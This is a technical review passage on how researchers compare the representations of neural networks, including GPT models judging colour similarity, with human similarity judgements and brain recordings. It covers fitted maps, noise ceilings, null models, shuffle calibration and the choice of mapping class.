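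| Reliability of the ratings | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On average, fitting raised the score from 0.37 to 0.68 on new pairs, almost as high as the reliability of the ratings, but only to 0.49 on new pictures. The improvement was therefore about three-fifths smaller for new pictures. When a sixth of the pairs are held out at random, each picture still appears in about 99 of the pairs used for fitting, so the weights can adapt to that picture. Feghhi and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on randomly chosen sentences.

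The weights also transferred poorly from one kind of object to another. Weights fitted to animals explained 0.02 of the variance for furniture, compared with 0.19 for the unfitted network. Fitting all six sets together raised the explained variance from 0.30 to 0.60. Peterson and colleagues then left out one set at a time and reported scores of 0.53 to 0.63, which they regard as a strong control. But leaving out animals, the easiest set to predict, gave the lowest score, and leaving out fruits gave 0.63, above the reliability of the fruit ratings. This pattern would arise if the scores measured fit to the five remaining sets instead of prediction of the one left out, so the scores are weak evidence of transfer to new kinds of object.

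Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers applied the weights to 120 new photographs in each set, grouped them by predicted similarity, and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned groups based on the reweighted features more easily than groups based on the original ones, so the fitted weights also helped to predict a different kind of behaviour. With older, hand-designed image features, reweighting made the groups harder to learn.

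Peterson and colleagues used two baselines. These hand-designed features scored lower than the networks trained to classify objects, and features in shuffled order never explained more than 1 per cent of the variance. The shuffled features show that the penalty prevented overfitting, but Peterson and colleagues did not test an untrained network, so their results do not show how much of the score came from training. Storrs and colleagues later found that fitting also raises the scores of untrained networks, though less than it raises those of trained networks.

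### A full linear map

Muttenthaler and colleagues used a much larger mapping class in 2022. They multiplied a network's activity by a square matrix W and fitted W, with a ridge penalty, to maximize the probability of people's odd-one-out choices. For a layer of 1,024 units, W has 1,048,576 weights, about 525,000 of which are free.

They tested the map on new objects. In each round, they used two-thirds of the objects for fitting and the rest for testing, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two groups. This left (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, of the triplets for fitting and (1/3)³, or about 4 per cent, for testing. Of the 1.46 million choices then available, about 433,000 remained for fitting. The larger maps had more free parameters than this, so fitting them relied on the penalty.

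The best networks reached 60 to 61.5 per cent on new objects. The fitted map also increased the networks' agreement with two other sets of judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. This increase is stronger evidence than a held-out test within one dataset, because the people, pictures and task all changed.

Before fitting, a network's accuracy at recognising objects barely predicted its agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10), and fitting raised the correlation only to 0.22. Architecture and size made almost no difference to agreement. The training data and training objective did matter, but fitting reduced the differences between objectives. Storrs and colleagues similarly found that fitting removed differences between architectures.

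A map that fits human judgements well can also damage a network. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary ridge map with one kept close to the original network. The second map's penalty pulled W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves relative similarities unchanged, rather than towards zero. Another term penalised changes in which pictures were close together. The researchers fitted both maps to the larger set of 4.7 million choices and again tested them on new objects.

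The table shows results for a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Its 768 features require about 590,000 weights.

| Measure | Original | Ridge map | Structure-preserving map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, new objects | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Correlation with Peterson and colleagues' ratings | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correlation with the arrangements collected by King and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
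| Average accuracy at learning categories from five examples | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |

The ridge map and the structure-preserving map matched human judgements equally well, but the ridge map impaired the network's ability to learn new categories. It also rearranged the finer structure, and only 12 per cent of pictures kept the same nearest neighbour, compared with 76 per cent after the structure-preserving map. Odd-one-out choices mostly concern broad categories, so they hardly constrain which pictures within a category are close together. A map can therefore reproduce the broad structure while preserving very little of the network's own fine structure.

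The researchers also fitted the structure-preserving map to false choices, in which the odd one out was always an object people had not picked. This either left the network unchanged or made it much worse at other tasks. So the improvement in learning depended on the content of the human judgements. The control does not show how well the map could reproduce a wrong similarity structure on new objects.

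### When the wrong network fits best

A fitted map may raise every network's score without preserving the differences between the networks. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested 20 pretrained networks on the odd-one-out choices with different mappings in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. The table summarises their published accuracies for each network.

| Mapping | Weights for 1,024 units | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
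|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9% | 53.7% |
| One weight per unit | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Full linear map | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% |

The full map gave the highest scores, but it also narrowed the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 percentage points to 9. With the full map, several of the best networks were statistically indistinguishable.

Avitan and Golan then tested whether the highest score identified the right network. They fitted each network to 4.5 million human choices and adjusted the randomness of its answers to match how often people disagree. One network then generated artificial choices to replace the human data. They fitted all 20 networks, including the one that generated the choices, to these choices from scratch and scored them on new images. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should score highest.

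With a few thousand choices, it won less than 20 per cent of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for an experiment, it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80 per cent. Limiting every network to the same number of features did not raise the success rate, and adding ten more networks reduced it to about 70 per cent.

The mistakes were systematic. One version of CLIP often won when another network had produced the data. Networks whose distances had changed most during the fit to people were the hardest to identify, probably because their artificial choices reflected a human-like structure that other networks already had in a more accessible form. The penalty pulls each map towards the network's original structure, so a network that starts close to the human structure has an advantage. Avitan and Golan cite *Aligning machine and human visual representations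 across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) in connection with this penalty.

Han and colleagues had found similar errors with noise-free activity. Avitan and Golan found that the errors persist with realistic human noise and a held-out test. The exact success rates apply only to these networks and this task, and the study provides no direct evidence about brain recordings.

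### Colour judgements from language models

Researchers can study colour in language models without fitted maps, because a language model can answer the same questions as a person. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding*, asked whether models can acquire the structure of colour without contact with the things that words describe. They thought a complete match was unlikely, because colour words do more than name colours and many things besides perception influence how people use them.

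Marjieh and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and timbres. The models' judgements correlated significantly with people's in all six cases, and their colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel. For 23 colours, the correlation reached about 0.8. Marjieh and colleagues interpret their results as a lower bound on the amount of perceptual information in language.

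However, the colour prompts gave each colour as a hex code, which lists the strengths of its red, green and blue components. For instance, pure red is FF0000 and a slightly darker red is E60000. A model that compared these numbers would get part of the similarity structure from its input. The answers are also only the model's outputs, so they don't show whether any layer of the network arranges colours in this way.

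*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita et al., 2023) tested how well simple formulas could match human similarity judgements of 93 colours. People rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different); 426 of them had typical colour vision and 257 had red–green colour blindness. Language models received the colours as hex codes. Kawakita and colleagues also computed distances between the colours in RGB, which uses the red, green and blue values directly, and in LAB, a colour space designed so that distances roughly follow perceived differences.

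GPT-4's answers had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the typical group's ratings, compared with 0.71 for LAB distances and 0.60 for RGB distances. A standard formula applied to the colour codes therefore gives most of GPT-4's correlation.

None of the six matrices in the main comparison came from an untrained language model or from word frequencies. An untrained model would be a poor control because it would reply with random text, and word frequencies would not help much when the prompt contains codes instead of colour names. A formula with a few weights, fitted to some of the ratings and tested on new colours, would be a stronger baseline for GPT-4 than fixed RGB or LAB distances.

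### Alignment without labels

An ordinary correlation between two dissimilarity matrices assumes that red in one corresponds to red in the other. Kawakita and colleagues removed this assumption by using Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which matches the rows of the two matrices without being given the colour names.

If D and D′ are the two matrices, the method looks for a table Γ whose entry Γᵢₖ says how strongly colour i in the first corresponds to colour k in the second. With n colours, each row and each column of Γ must add up to 1/n, so that every colour counts equally. The method chooses Γ to minimise

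Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l. A term in the sum is large if the table pairs i with k and j with l although the distance between i and j differs from the distance between k and l. The best table is therefore the one that preserves distances most closely.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from some table Γ, and add a term of strength ε that favours spreading each colour's correspondence over several others. This makes the problem easier to solve.
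2. Adjust Γ until the total stops falling. The result may be only a local minimum, meaning that small changes make it worse but a very different table might be better.
3. Repeat from different starting tables and with different values of ε, and keep the table with the lowest sum of squared mismatches. Kawakita and colleagues ran 500 attempts for each comparison.
4. Only then reveal the colour names, and count how many colours the table matched correctly.

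With 93 colours, random matching gets one right on average, or 1.1 per cent. The table compares each matrix with that of the group with typical colour vision.

| Compared matrix | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's answers matched 85 of the 93 colours correctly. LAB distances matched only four, although their correlation was just 0.06 lower. Many of GPT-3.5's wrong matches were between similar colours, which suggests that its answers captured the rough layout of the colours but not the detail. Aligning GPT-4 with the group with colour blindness matched only one colour of the 93, despite a correlation of 0.67. A version of GPT-4 that received patches of colour instead of codes gave similar results, with a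 slightly lower matching rate.

Unlabelled alignment is harder to pass than a test that uses a fitted linear map or an ordinary correlation. It can pair 93 colours with 93 others in about 10¹⁴⁴ ways, far more choice than any linear map offers. But it chooses a pairing only to preserve distances and does not use the colour names until the matching is finished, so this freedom does not help its score. A fitted map uses its freedom to move the activity towards the same structure it is scored on. An ordinary correlation can be high when two matrices agree only about broad groups, such as reds against blues, while unlabelled alignment has to match individual colours correctly.

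### Symmetry and near-symmetry

A low matching rate is harder to interpret than a high one. The search may have missed the best match, which researchers can check by computing the mismatch for the correct pairing. If that is lower than the mismatch the search found, the search failed. The structure may also match itself equally well in several ways.

For example, if eight hues are evenly spaced on a circle, rotating the circle by 45 degrees moves each hue to its neighbour's place and leaves all 28 distances unchanged. Eight rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and eight reflections preserve the distances, so two identical hue circles have 16 equally good matches, only one of which is correct. On average, the 16 matches get one hue in eight right, the same as guessing, even though an ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances, with the hues labelled, would be 1.

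Real judgements aren't perfectly regular, but a slight irregularity may not be enough to identify the correct match. In Ekman's table for four hues, swapping indigo with green and yellow with red leaves four of the six distances the same and exchanges the other two, indigo–red (0.87) and green–yellow (0.86). The correct match is therefore better than one with every colour wrong by only 0.01 on each of two pairs. If a second group of people gave the same ratings with these two values reversed, their matrix would correlate 0.996 with Ekman's, yet the best unlabelled match would get all four hues wrong.

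The 93 colours probably avoided most of this problem because they do not form a single even ring. When colours also differ in lightness and saturation, yellow can be bright and vivid while blue is dark, and the method can use such differences to tell them apart. An evenly spaced set of hues, though natural for showing a colour circle, would be the worst choice for this test. The matching rate therefore depends on the choice of stimuli as well as on the systems compared.

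## Noise ceilings and null models

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret. A correlation of 0.3 between a network and a brain area may be close to the best that noisy recordings allow, or it may be no higher than an unrelated system would achieve. Researchers therefore compare the score with a noise ceiling, which estimates the highest achievable score, and with null models, which show what score arises without the property of interest.

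### Calculating a noise ceiling

A voxel responds slightly differently each time a person sees the same picture, and no model of the picture can predict these differences. To estimate the noise ceiling, researchers show each stimulus several times and measure how well the responses agree.

Suppose a researcher shows 100 pictures eight times each. She averages a voxel's responses over four presentations of each picture, does the same for the other four, and finds that the two sets of averages correlate 0.5. Both contain the same signal, and each contains its own noise. Their correlation is the signal's share of the variance, so a correlation of 0.5 means that noise and signal contribute equally. Averaging all eight presentations halves the noise, which raises the signal's share to

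1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67

This share is the reliability of the averaged responses. In general, it equals 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. This formula is the Spearman–Brown correction. A perfect model would predict the signal exactly, and its predictions would have a correlation with the averaged responses equal to the square root of the reliability, √0.67 = 0.82, which is the noise ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate 0.6 with the averaged responses, its normalised score is 0.6/0.82 = 0.73.

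Forgetting the square root makes a model look better than it is. Dividing 0.6 by 0.67 gives 0.90, whereas dividing it by the square root of 0.67 gives 0.73. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, credit van Bree and colleagues with showing that this confusion is common. A normalised correlation must also be squared to give a share of the explainable variance. *TRIBE* (2025), which describes a model that predicts brain activity during films, reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and concludes that the model captures 54 per cent of the explainable variance, but squaring 0.54 gives about 29 per cent.

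The ceiling is a property of the dataset rather than of the brain area. Showing each picture 16 times instead of eight would raise the ceiling in the example from 0.82 to 0.89, and the same model's raw correlation from 0.60 to about 0.66. Researchers can therefore compare normalised scores across datasets more safely than raw ones, provided they have estimated the ceilings correctly.

Maier and colleagues derived formulas for the common estimation methods and compared them with simulations and with fMRI and EEG recordings. They found that each method underestimates the true ceiling in different settings. One method estimates noise from how much responses to a stimulus vary between presentations. If a voxel's sensitivity changes between presentations, perhaps because the person becomes tired, the method counts this change as noise.

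For example, suppose a voxel expresses the signal with strengths 0, 1 and 2 on three presentations, and the noise left after averaging has half the variance of the average signal. Maier and colleagues' formulas give a true ceiling of 0.82 but an estimated ceiling of 0.67. A model with a raw correlation of 0.6 would then appear to reach 90 per cent of the ceiling instead of 73 per cent.

Noise can also make the ceiling too high. Benjamini and Yu (2013), in *The Shuffle Estimator for Explainable Variance in fMRI Experiments*, analysed recordings of one person who saw 120 photographs 13 times each. All 13 presentations of a photograph were in the same scanning session, and noise was strongly correlated within sessions. Standard formulas can count noise shared by several presentations as a response to the photograph. Benjamini and Yu shuffled the measurements to mix up responses to different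 photographs while keeping the pattern of the noise, then estimated the signal from the resulting drop in variance. Across 1,250 voxels in V1, the correlation between their ceilings and the accuracy of a published encoding model was above 0.9.

### Lower and upper bounds for dissimilarity matrices

RSA needs a different calculation because researchers often compare a model with dissimilarity matrices from several people, which vary because of noise and individual differences. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes software that shows the ceiling as a range. In a test on simulated recordings from 12 people, the model that had generated the data fell inside the range.

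For the upper bound of the noise ceiling, the researcher averages everyone's matrices, correlates each person's matrix with this average, and takes the mean of the correlations. The average stands in for the perfect model. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* explains that this slightly overestimates the perfect model's score because the average includes each person's own noise. For the lower bound, the researcher instead correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. This underestimates the score because that average is still noisy. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes the upper and lower bounds as the overfitted and cross-validated scores, respectively, of a model flexible enough to take any form.

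A simple calculation shows how far apart the bounds can be. Suppose each of n people's matrices consists of a shared structure with variance 1 and independent noise with variance v. The expected scores are approximately

upper bound = √[(1 + v/n)/(1 + v)]

true model = 1/√(1 + v)

lower bound = 1/√[(1 + v)(1 + v/(n − 1))]

With v = 3, the true model scores 0.50 however many people take part.

| People | Lower bound | Upper bound | Correlation with the shared structure that reaches the lower bound | Upper bound if the matrices are pure noise |
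|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The last column uses the result from *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) that the upper bound approaches 1/√n when the matrices contain only noise. With four people, an upper bound of 0.50 may therefore mean that their matrices share no structure. The lower bound would then be about zero, so researchers should check that it is clearly positive.

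That study scores models relative to the lower bound, which makes them look slightly better. The image network DINOv2 reached 51 per cent of the lower bound. As a check, the study also took the network's correlation of 0.390 with the group's average matrix and corrected it for noise in that matrix. The matrix's split-half reliability was 0.578, or 0.732 after the Spearman–Brown correction, so the corrected correlation was 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456.

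### What a ceiling cannot show

A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that researchers cannot statistically reject such a model without more data, but failing to reject a model does not confirm it. In Leutenegger's recordings of V1, a model based only on each picture's average brightness reached the lower bound of the ceiling, although V1 responds to more than average brightness.

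Noisy data make this outcome more likely. In the table above, a model that correlates only 0.71 with the shared structure reaches the lower bound with four people, but it would need a correlation of 0.94 with 24. Adding people or repeating stimuli makes "at the ceiling" a stronger claim, because fewer wrong models can reach the ceiling.

A small set of stimuli has a similar effect. One in three randomly arranged areas correlates 0.87 with Ekman's four hues, so a third of such areas would reach a ceiling of 0.85. Better recordings would not solve this problem, because so few stimuli give too few distances to test. They also would not help if the stimulus features were correlated, as length and brightness were in the earlier example.

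The ceiling also does not depend on the mapping, because researchers calculate it from the brain recordings alone. It is the same for a mapping with no fitted weights as for one with half a million, so a normalised score of 0.9 might come from a close resemblance between the two systems or from a mapping with enough weights to produce that resemblance.

### Other brains as the reference

Another option is to apply the same mapping to a second person's brain instead of the model. The score then shows how much resemblance to expect between two systems of the same kind. Feather and colleagues proposed such a standard in 2025, called the NeuroAI Turing Test, which a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does.

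In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to fMRI recordings of ten people who watched three-second video clips. They fitted on about 1,000 clips, each shown three times, and tested on 102 others, each shown ten times. They compared 19 regions of visual cortex with 47 networks, including image classifiers, networks trained on video without labels, CLIP, and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of scenes. For each region they chose a network's best layer on the fitting clips, then scored that layer on the test clips with RSA and with a ridge-regression encoding model.

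The researchers calculated a pairwise reference, which compared 50 pairs of individual brains, and a second reference, which compared each person with the average of the remaining nine. The best networks matched or exceeded the pairwise reference in almost every region with the encoding model, but they did not show the same signs of having reached the limit with RSA.

Exceeding the pairwise reference does not make a network more brain-like than another brain, because the reference is affected by noise in both the predicted voxels and the voxels used to predict them. According to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), the usual correction accounts for noise in the predicted voxels but not in the voxels used as predictors. An artificial network has no such noise in its predictors.

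The effect can be large. With v = 3, two people's matrices correlate only 0.25 on average, while one person's matrix correlates 0.43 with the average of nine others. A perfect, noise-free model scores 0.50, so a model that correlates only 0.5 with the shared structure would score 0.25, the same as the pairwise reference. Höfling and colleagues acknowledge that the average of nine people is less affected by noise and may be a more meaningful target.

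Many networks also had nearly equal scores. The researchers treated a network as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95 per cent confidence interval, estimated by resampling the ten people. Several networks met this condition in most regions. The top group for visual cortex as a whole included CLIP, the network trained on three-dimensional scenes, and V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels.

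To separate them, Höfling and colleagues measured how well each region in one person's brain matched all 19 regions in another's. These 19 scores are the region's alignment pattern. V1, for example, should match other early areas better than it matches areas that respond to faces. The patterns were similar across people and differed between regions. In six regions, they also resembled the pattern of nerve-fibre connections in a separate group of 1,065 people more closely than chance would predict.

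The researchers then calculated the same list for each network, using the layer that best matched the region, and correlated it with the brain's list. No network agreed with the brain as well as brains agreed with each other, and the networks with the highest scores for a region often did not have the most brain-like pattern. V-JEPA 2 ranked highly on ordinary scores but dropped out in most regions once a network also had to match the pattern. With the encoding model, these networks scored about as well on V1 as on higher areas, so a high score on V1 was weak evidence that they resembled V1 in particular.

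This is a useful check on flexible mappings, because a map that can fit anything will tend to score well everywhere instead of producing the uneven scores of a real region. But scans of different people also share effects of blood supply, anatomy and scanner distortion. These effects may contribute to the patterns that people have in common, and no artificial network would reproduce them.

### Null models

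A null model lacks the property that a researcher wants to demonstrate but keeps some other features that could produce a high score. The features it keeps determine which explanation it can rule out.

| Null model | What researchers can learn from it | Does it expose capacity? | Does it expose inherited structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled stimulus labels | Whether the two systems arrange the stimuli alike at all | Yes, if they refit the mapping after each shuffle | No |
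| Random vectors | Whether any set of features of the same size would score as well | Yes | No |
| Simple stimulus features | Whether a known property such as brightness accounts for the score | Usually not, because there are few of them | Yes, for the properties included |
| Untrained network | Whether the architecture and the input are enough | Yes, under the same mapping | Yes |

To shuffle stimulus labels, researchers reorder the rows and columns of one dissimilarity matrix together, so that the distances stay the same but belong to the wrong stimuli. They recalculate the score, repeat this many times, and count how often a shuffled matrix scores as high as the real one. Nili and colleagues used this test on recordings from four people, too few to test whether a result holds across people. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* uses the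 same test to judge correlations between model matrices and those of monkey and human brains.

The test needs enough stimuli. With four evenly spaced hues, the chance probability of a match is at least one in three. Six hues have 60 arrangements, which lowers the minimum to 0.017.

With a fitted mapping, the researcher has to repeat the whole fit after every shuffle. For example, a linear map can send the eight single-hue units perfectly to the hue circle, but refitting after a shuffle matches the scrambled order just as perfectly, so the match is correctly judged not significant. If the researcher fitted the map once and shuffled only its output, the true order would be the best of 2,520, and a worthless match would look highly significant.

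The shuffle test does not detect structure inherited from the input. The two untrained units that receive cos θ and sin θ have distances that correlate 0.86 with the hue circle, far better than almost any shuffled order would. They pass the test because shuffling breaks the link with the input as well as with the target. Comparison with a simple-feature model shows that the structure was inherited. The input signals alone correlate 1 with the hue circle, so the units weakened the match.

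Random vectors can be used to test a mapping's capacity, because a mapping with enough weights can fit even these. But they carry no information about the stimuli, so a network that predicts the neural data better than they do may only be passing on what was in the input.

An untrained network's score can reflect either problem without showing which, so it helps to compare it with random vectors and simple features under the same mapping.

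Another control uses a network with a similar architecture but different training data. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 language models with fMRI recordings of six people who read 243 sentences. Three control models had a similar architecture and learned the same task, filling in missing items, but from protein data instead of text. The language models predicted brain activity and the protein models did not, so training alone was not enough to produce a match.

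The protein models are a weak control for knowledge of language, however. They usually have a vocabulary of amino acids, so English sentences probably reach them in a garbled form, and they might fail for that reason alone. Parra also divides the correlations by a noise ceiling of 0.32, so the highest score, 0.65, corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.21. Parra held out a fifth of the sentences at a time and does not mention keeping passages together. If neighbouring sentences were split between the fitting and test data, some of that score may reflect the timing of the recordings, as Feghhi and colleagues found.

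### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Even when two systems are unrelated, wide networks get high CKA scores, and searching through many layers raises the best score further. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction for both effects that works for any similarity measure. To compare two networks, a researcher takes the following steps:

1. Calculate the similarity of every layer of one network to every layer of the other, and record the highest value.
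2. Shuffle the stimuli of the second network, using the same shuffle for all its layers, so that each response in one network is paired with the response to an arbitrary stimulus in the other.
3. Recalculate all the similarities and again record only the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their simulations.
5. Sort the 200 shuffled maxima together with the real one, from lowest to highest, and take the 191st of the 201 values as the threshold c. A real score above c is among the top ten, which happens by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.
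6. Set the calibrated score to zero if the real score s is no higher than c, and otherwise to

(s − c)/(1 − c)

The rescaling keeps a perfect score at 1. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10. Two pairs of networks with the same raw score can therefore have very different calibrated scores.

The researcher must shuffle before taking the maximum. If she calibrated each pair of layers separately, about 5 per cent of unrelated pairs would pass, which is 14 of the 288 pairs in a comparison of a 12-layer and a 24-layer network, and the best of these would look like a discovery. Gröger and colleagues found in simulations that scores still rose with network depth after separate calibration. The researcher must also use the same shuffle for all layers. Neighbouring layers respond alike, and shuffling each one separately would remove this resemblance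 and produce the wrong distribution of maxima.

The procedure assumes that, if the systems were unrelated, any stimulus could swap places with any other. This assumption fails for sentences from the same passage, whose responses resemble each other because they are close in time. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, such as moving whole passages. Like every shuffle test, the calibration also cannot detect structure inherited from the input.

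### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues used their method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks grow more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they converge on the same statistical model of the world. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of networks, each with one vision network and one language network, on 1,024 images with matching texts.

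Before calibration, CKA similarity rose with the capability of the language model (correlation 0.86). After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues saw no systematic increase in similarity with size. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which is measured after rotating one set of responses to fit the other, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Calibration hardly changed the proportion of shared nearest neighbours, whose correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Comparisons between video networks and language models gave the same result. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry was therefore an effect of network size, but more capable networks were also more similar in which items they represented as most alike.

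Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local relationships and not on global ones. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this conclusion rests on comparing two measures that differ in more than one way. Counting shared neighbours only requires agreement about which items go together, whereas CKA depends on the sizes of the similarities. Shared neighbours are also local, whereas CKA covers all pairs.

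To separate these factors, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores sizes, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the proportion of links that both networks' trees share. After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of networks shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger networks generally shared more. The scores correlated at 0.97 with those for shared neighbours.

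They then required the links to have similar lengths. Each shared link counted with a weight of

exp(−|log D − log D′|/τ)

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two networks, rescaled to be comparable, and a smaller τ is stricter. The table gives the share of the original calibrated score that remained.

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
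|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because the weights are never greater than 1. More importantly, their increase with network size also weakened at both scales as the requirement became stricter. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

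The evidence for distances is stronger than the evidence for global structure. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. Each of these links can connect at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so they make up more than half of the tree's links. The supposedly global measure therefore overlaps with the local one by construction, which may explain part of the 0.97 correlation.

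For hues, this distinction is between the order of colours around the circle and the distances between them. Two systems could have the same neighbouring hues but differ in whether red is nearer to yellow than blue is to green. A neighbour measure could give such systems a perfect score, while RSA would give them a lower one.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Shuffling can't remove the similarity that two systems inherit from the same stimuli, but the correction by Cui and colleagues subtracts it. If K is a system's table of response similarities and K₀ is the table of similarities between the inputs, the corrected table is

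K − αK₀, where α = Σ K₀ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ K₀ᵢⱼ²

Two random networks scored lower than two trained ones only after this correction. Cui and colleagues also tested the correction on networks they had trained further on new kinds of data. A network should change more when the new data differ more from the original. They measured how different two kinds of data were by how easily a classifier could tell them apart. For a language model trained further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text, the rank correlation between the similarity of the data and the similarity of the networks was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. For photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings, the correction raised it from 0.80 to 0.90. The correction made little difference when they used similarity to predict how accurately networks would classify distorted images, raising the average correlation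 from 0.139 to 0.145.

The method assumes that a system's similarities are a multiple of the input similarities plus something else. Adding squared and higher terms hardly improved the fit, especially in early layers, but Cui and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in deep layers. They also tried subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of the input similarities. This made trained networks easier to detect in deep layers, but it discards everything the earlier layers computed, and eventually the score no longer reflects what the networks do.

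Subtracting the input has a similar cost if the input's structure is part of what a system represents. The two untrained units that receive cos θ and sin θ make this clear. For hues i and j, the product of the input signals is cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), the similarity structure of the hue circle. The product of the units' responses is

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + ½ cos(θᵢ + θⱼ − 60°)

With eight evenly spaced hues, α is exactly 1, so the correction removes the whole first term, which accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the table. The remaining 20 per cent describes only how the units stretch the circle into an ellipse. A system that reproduced the circle without distortion would have nothing left to compare, so the correction would penalise it for being accurate.

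Whether this is a fault depends on the question. To find out whether two networks learned the same thing, researchers should remove what both received from the images. But a brain area that preserves the relations among lights may be doing exactly what colour vision requires, and subtracting those relations would hide it. In that case it is more informative to keep the original score and also report how well the input itself matches the target. If an area matches people's colour judgements better than the wavelengths or the responses of the eye's receptors do, the difference may be something the brain has added.

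## Limits on the complexity of the mapping

Researchers can test a mapping with null models after choosing it, but they can also limit its complexity beforehand so that it cannot create the structure they are looking for. Limits matter because a linear map from enough units can produce any arrangement of the stimuli. But a mapping can also be too strict. If it requires every neuron in one brain to have a counterpart in another, it will fail to match even two people who see colours alike.

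### What counts as the same representation

Each mapping class implies a definition of sameness, under which two systems have the same representation if some mapping in the class turns the responses of one into those of the other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) used this definition to build distances between neural networks.

The table lists the main classes from strict to loose. For each class, the last column gives a system that counts as the same as a reference system under that class, but not under any stricter one. The reference system has two units, which respond to a hue at angle θ with cos θ and sin θ.

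| Mapping class | Differences it ignores | Responses that count as the same as (cos θ, sin θ) |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Order of the units | (sin θ, cos θ) |
| Rotation | Also any rotation or reflection of all the responses together | (cos(θ − 45°), sin(θ − 45°)) |
| Feature reweighting, then comparing distances | Also how strongly each unit responds | (cos(θ − 45°), 2 sin(θ − 45°)) |
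| Linear map | Also stretching and skewing in any direction | (cos θ, cos(θ − 60°)) |
| Nonlinear map | Also any distortion that keeps different hues apart | (cos³θ, sin³θ) |

Regularised linear maps have no row of their own, because a ridge penalty does not remove any map from the linear class. It only makes maps with large weights costly. Williams and colleagues describe a similar gradation. They centre the responses X and rescale them to

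X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

before looking for the best rotation. With α = 1 the responses stay as they were, and only rotations count as harmless. With α = 0 the activity varies equally in every direction, and any two systems related by an invertible linear map become the same. Values in between give a regularised comparison.

The number of free parameters in a class of mappings is a poor guide to how much the class can distort a similarity structure. A rotation of 1,000 units has 499,500 free parameters, whereas feature reweighting has only 1,000. But reweighting can bring a system closer to a target similarity structure, and a rotation cannot, because it leaves every distance unchanged.

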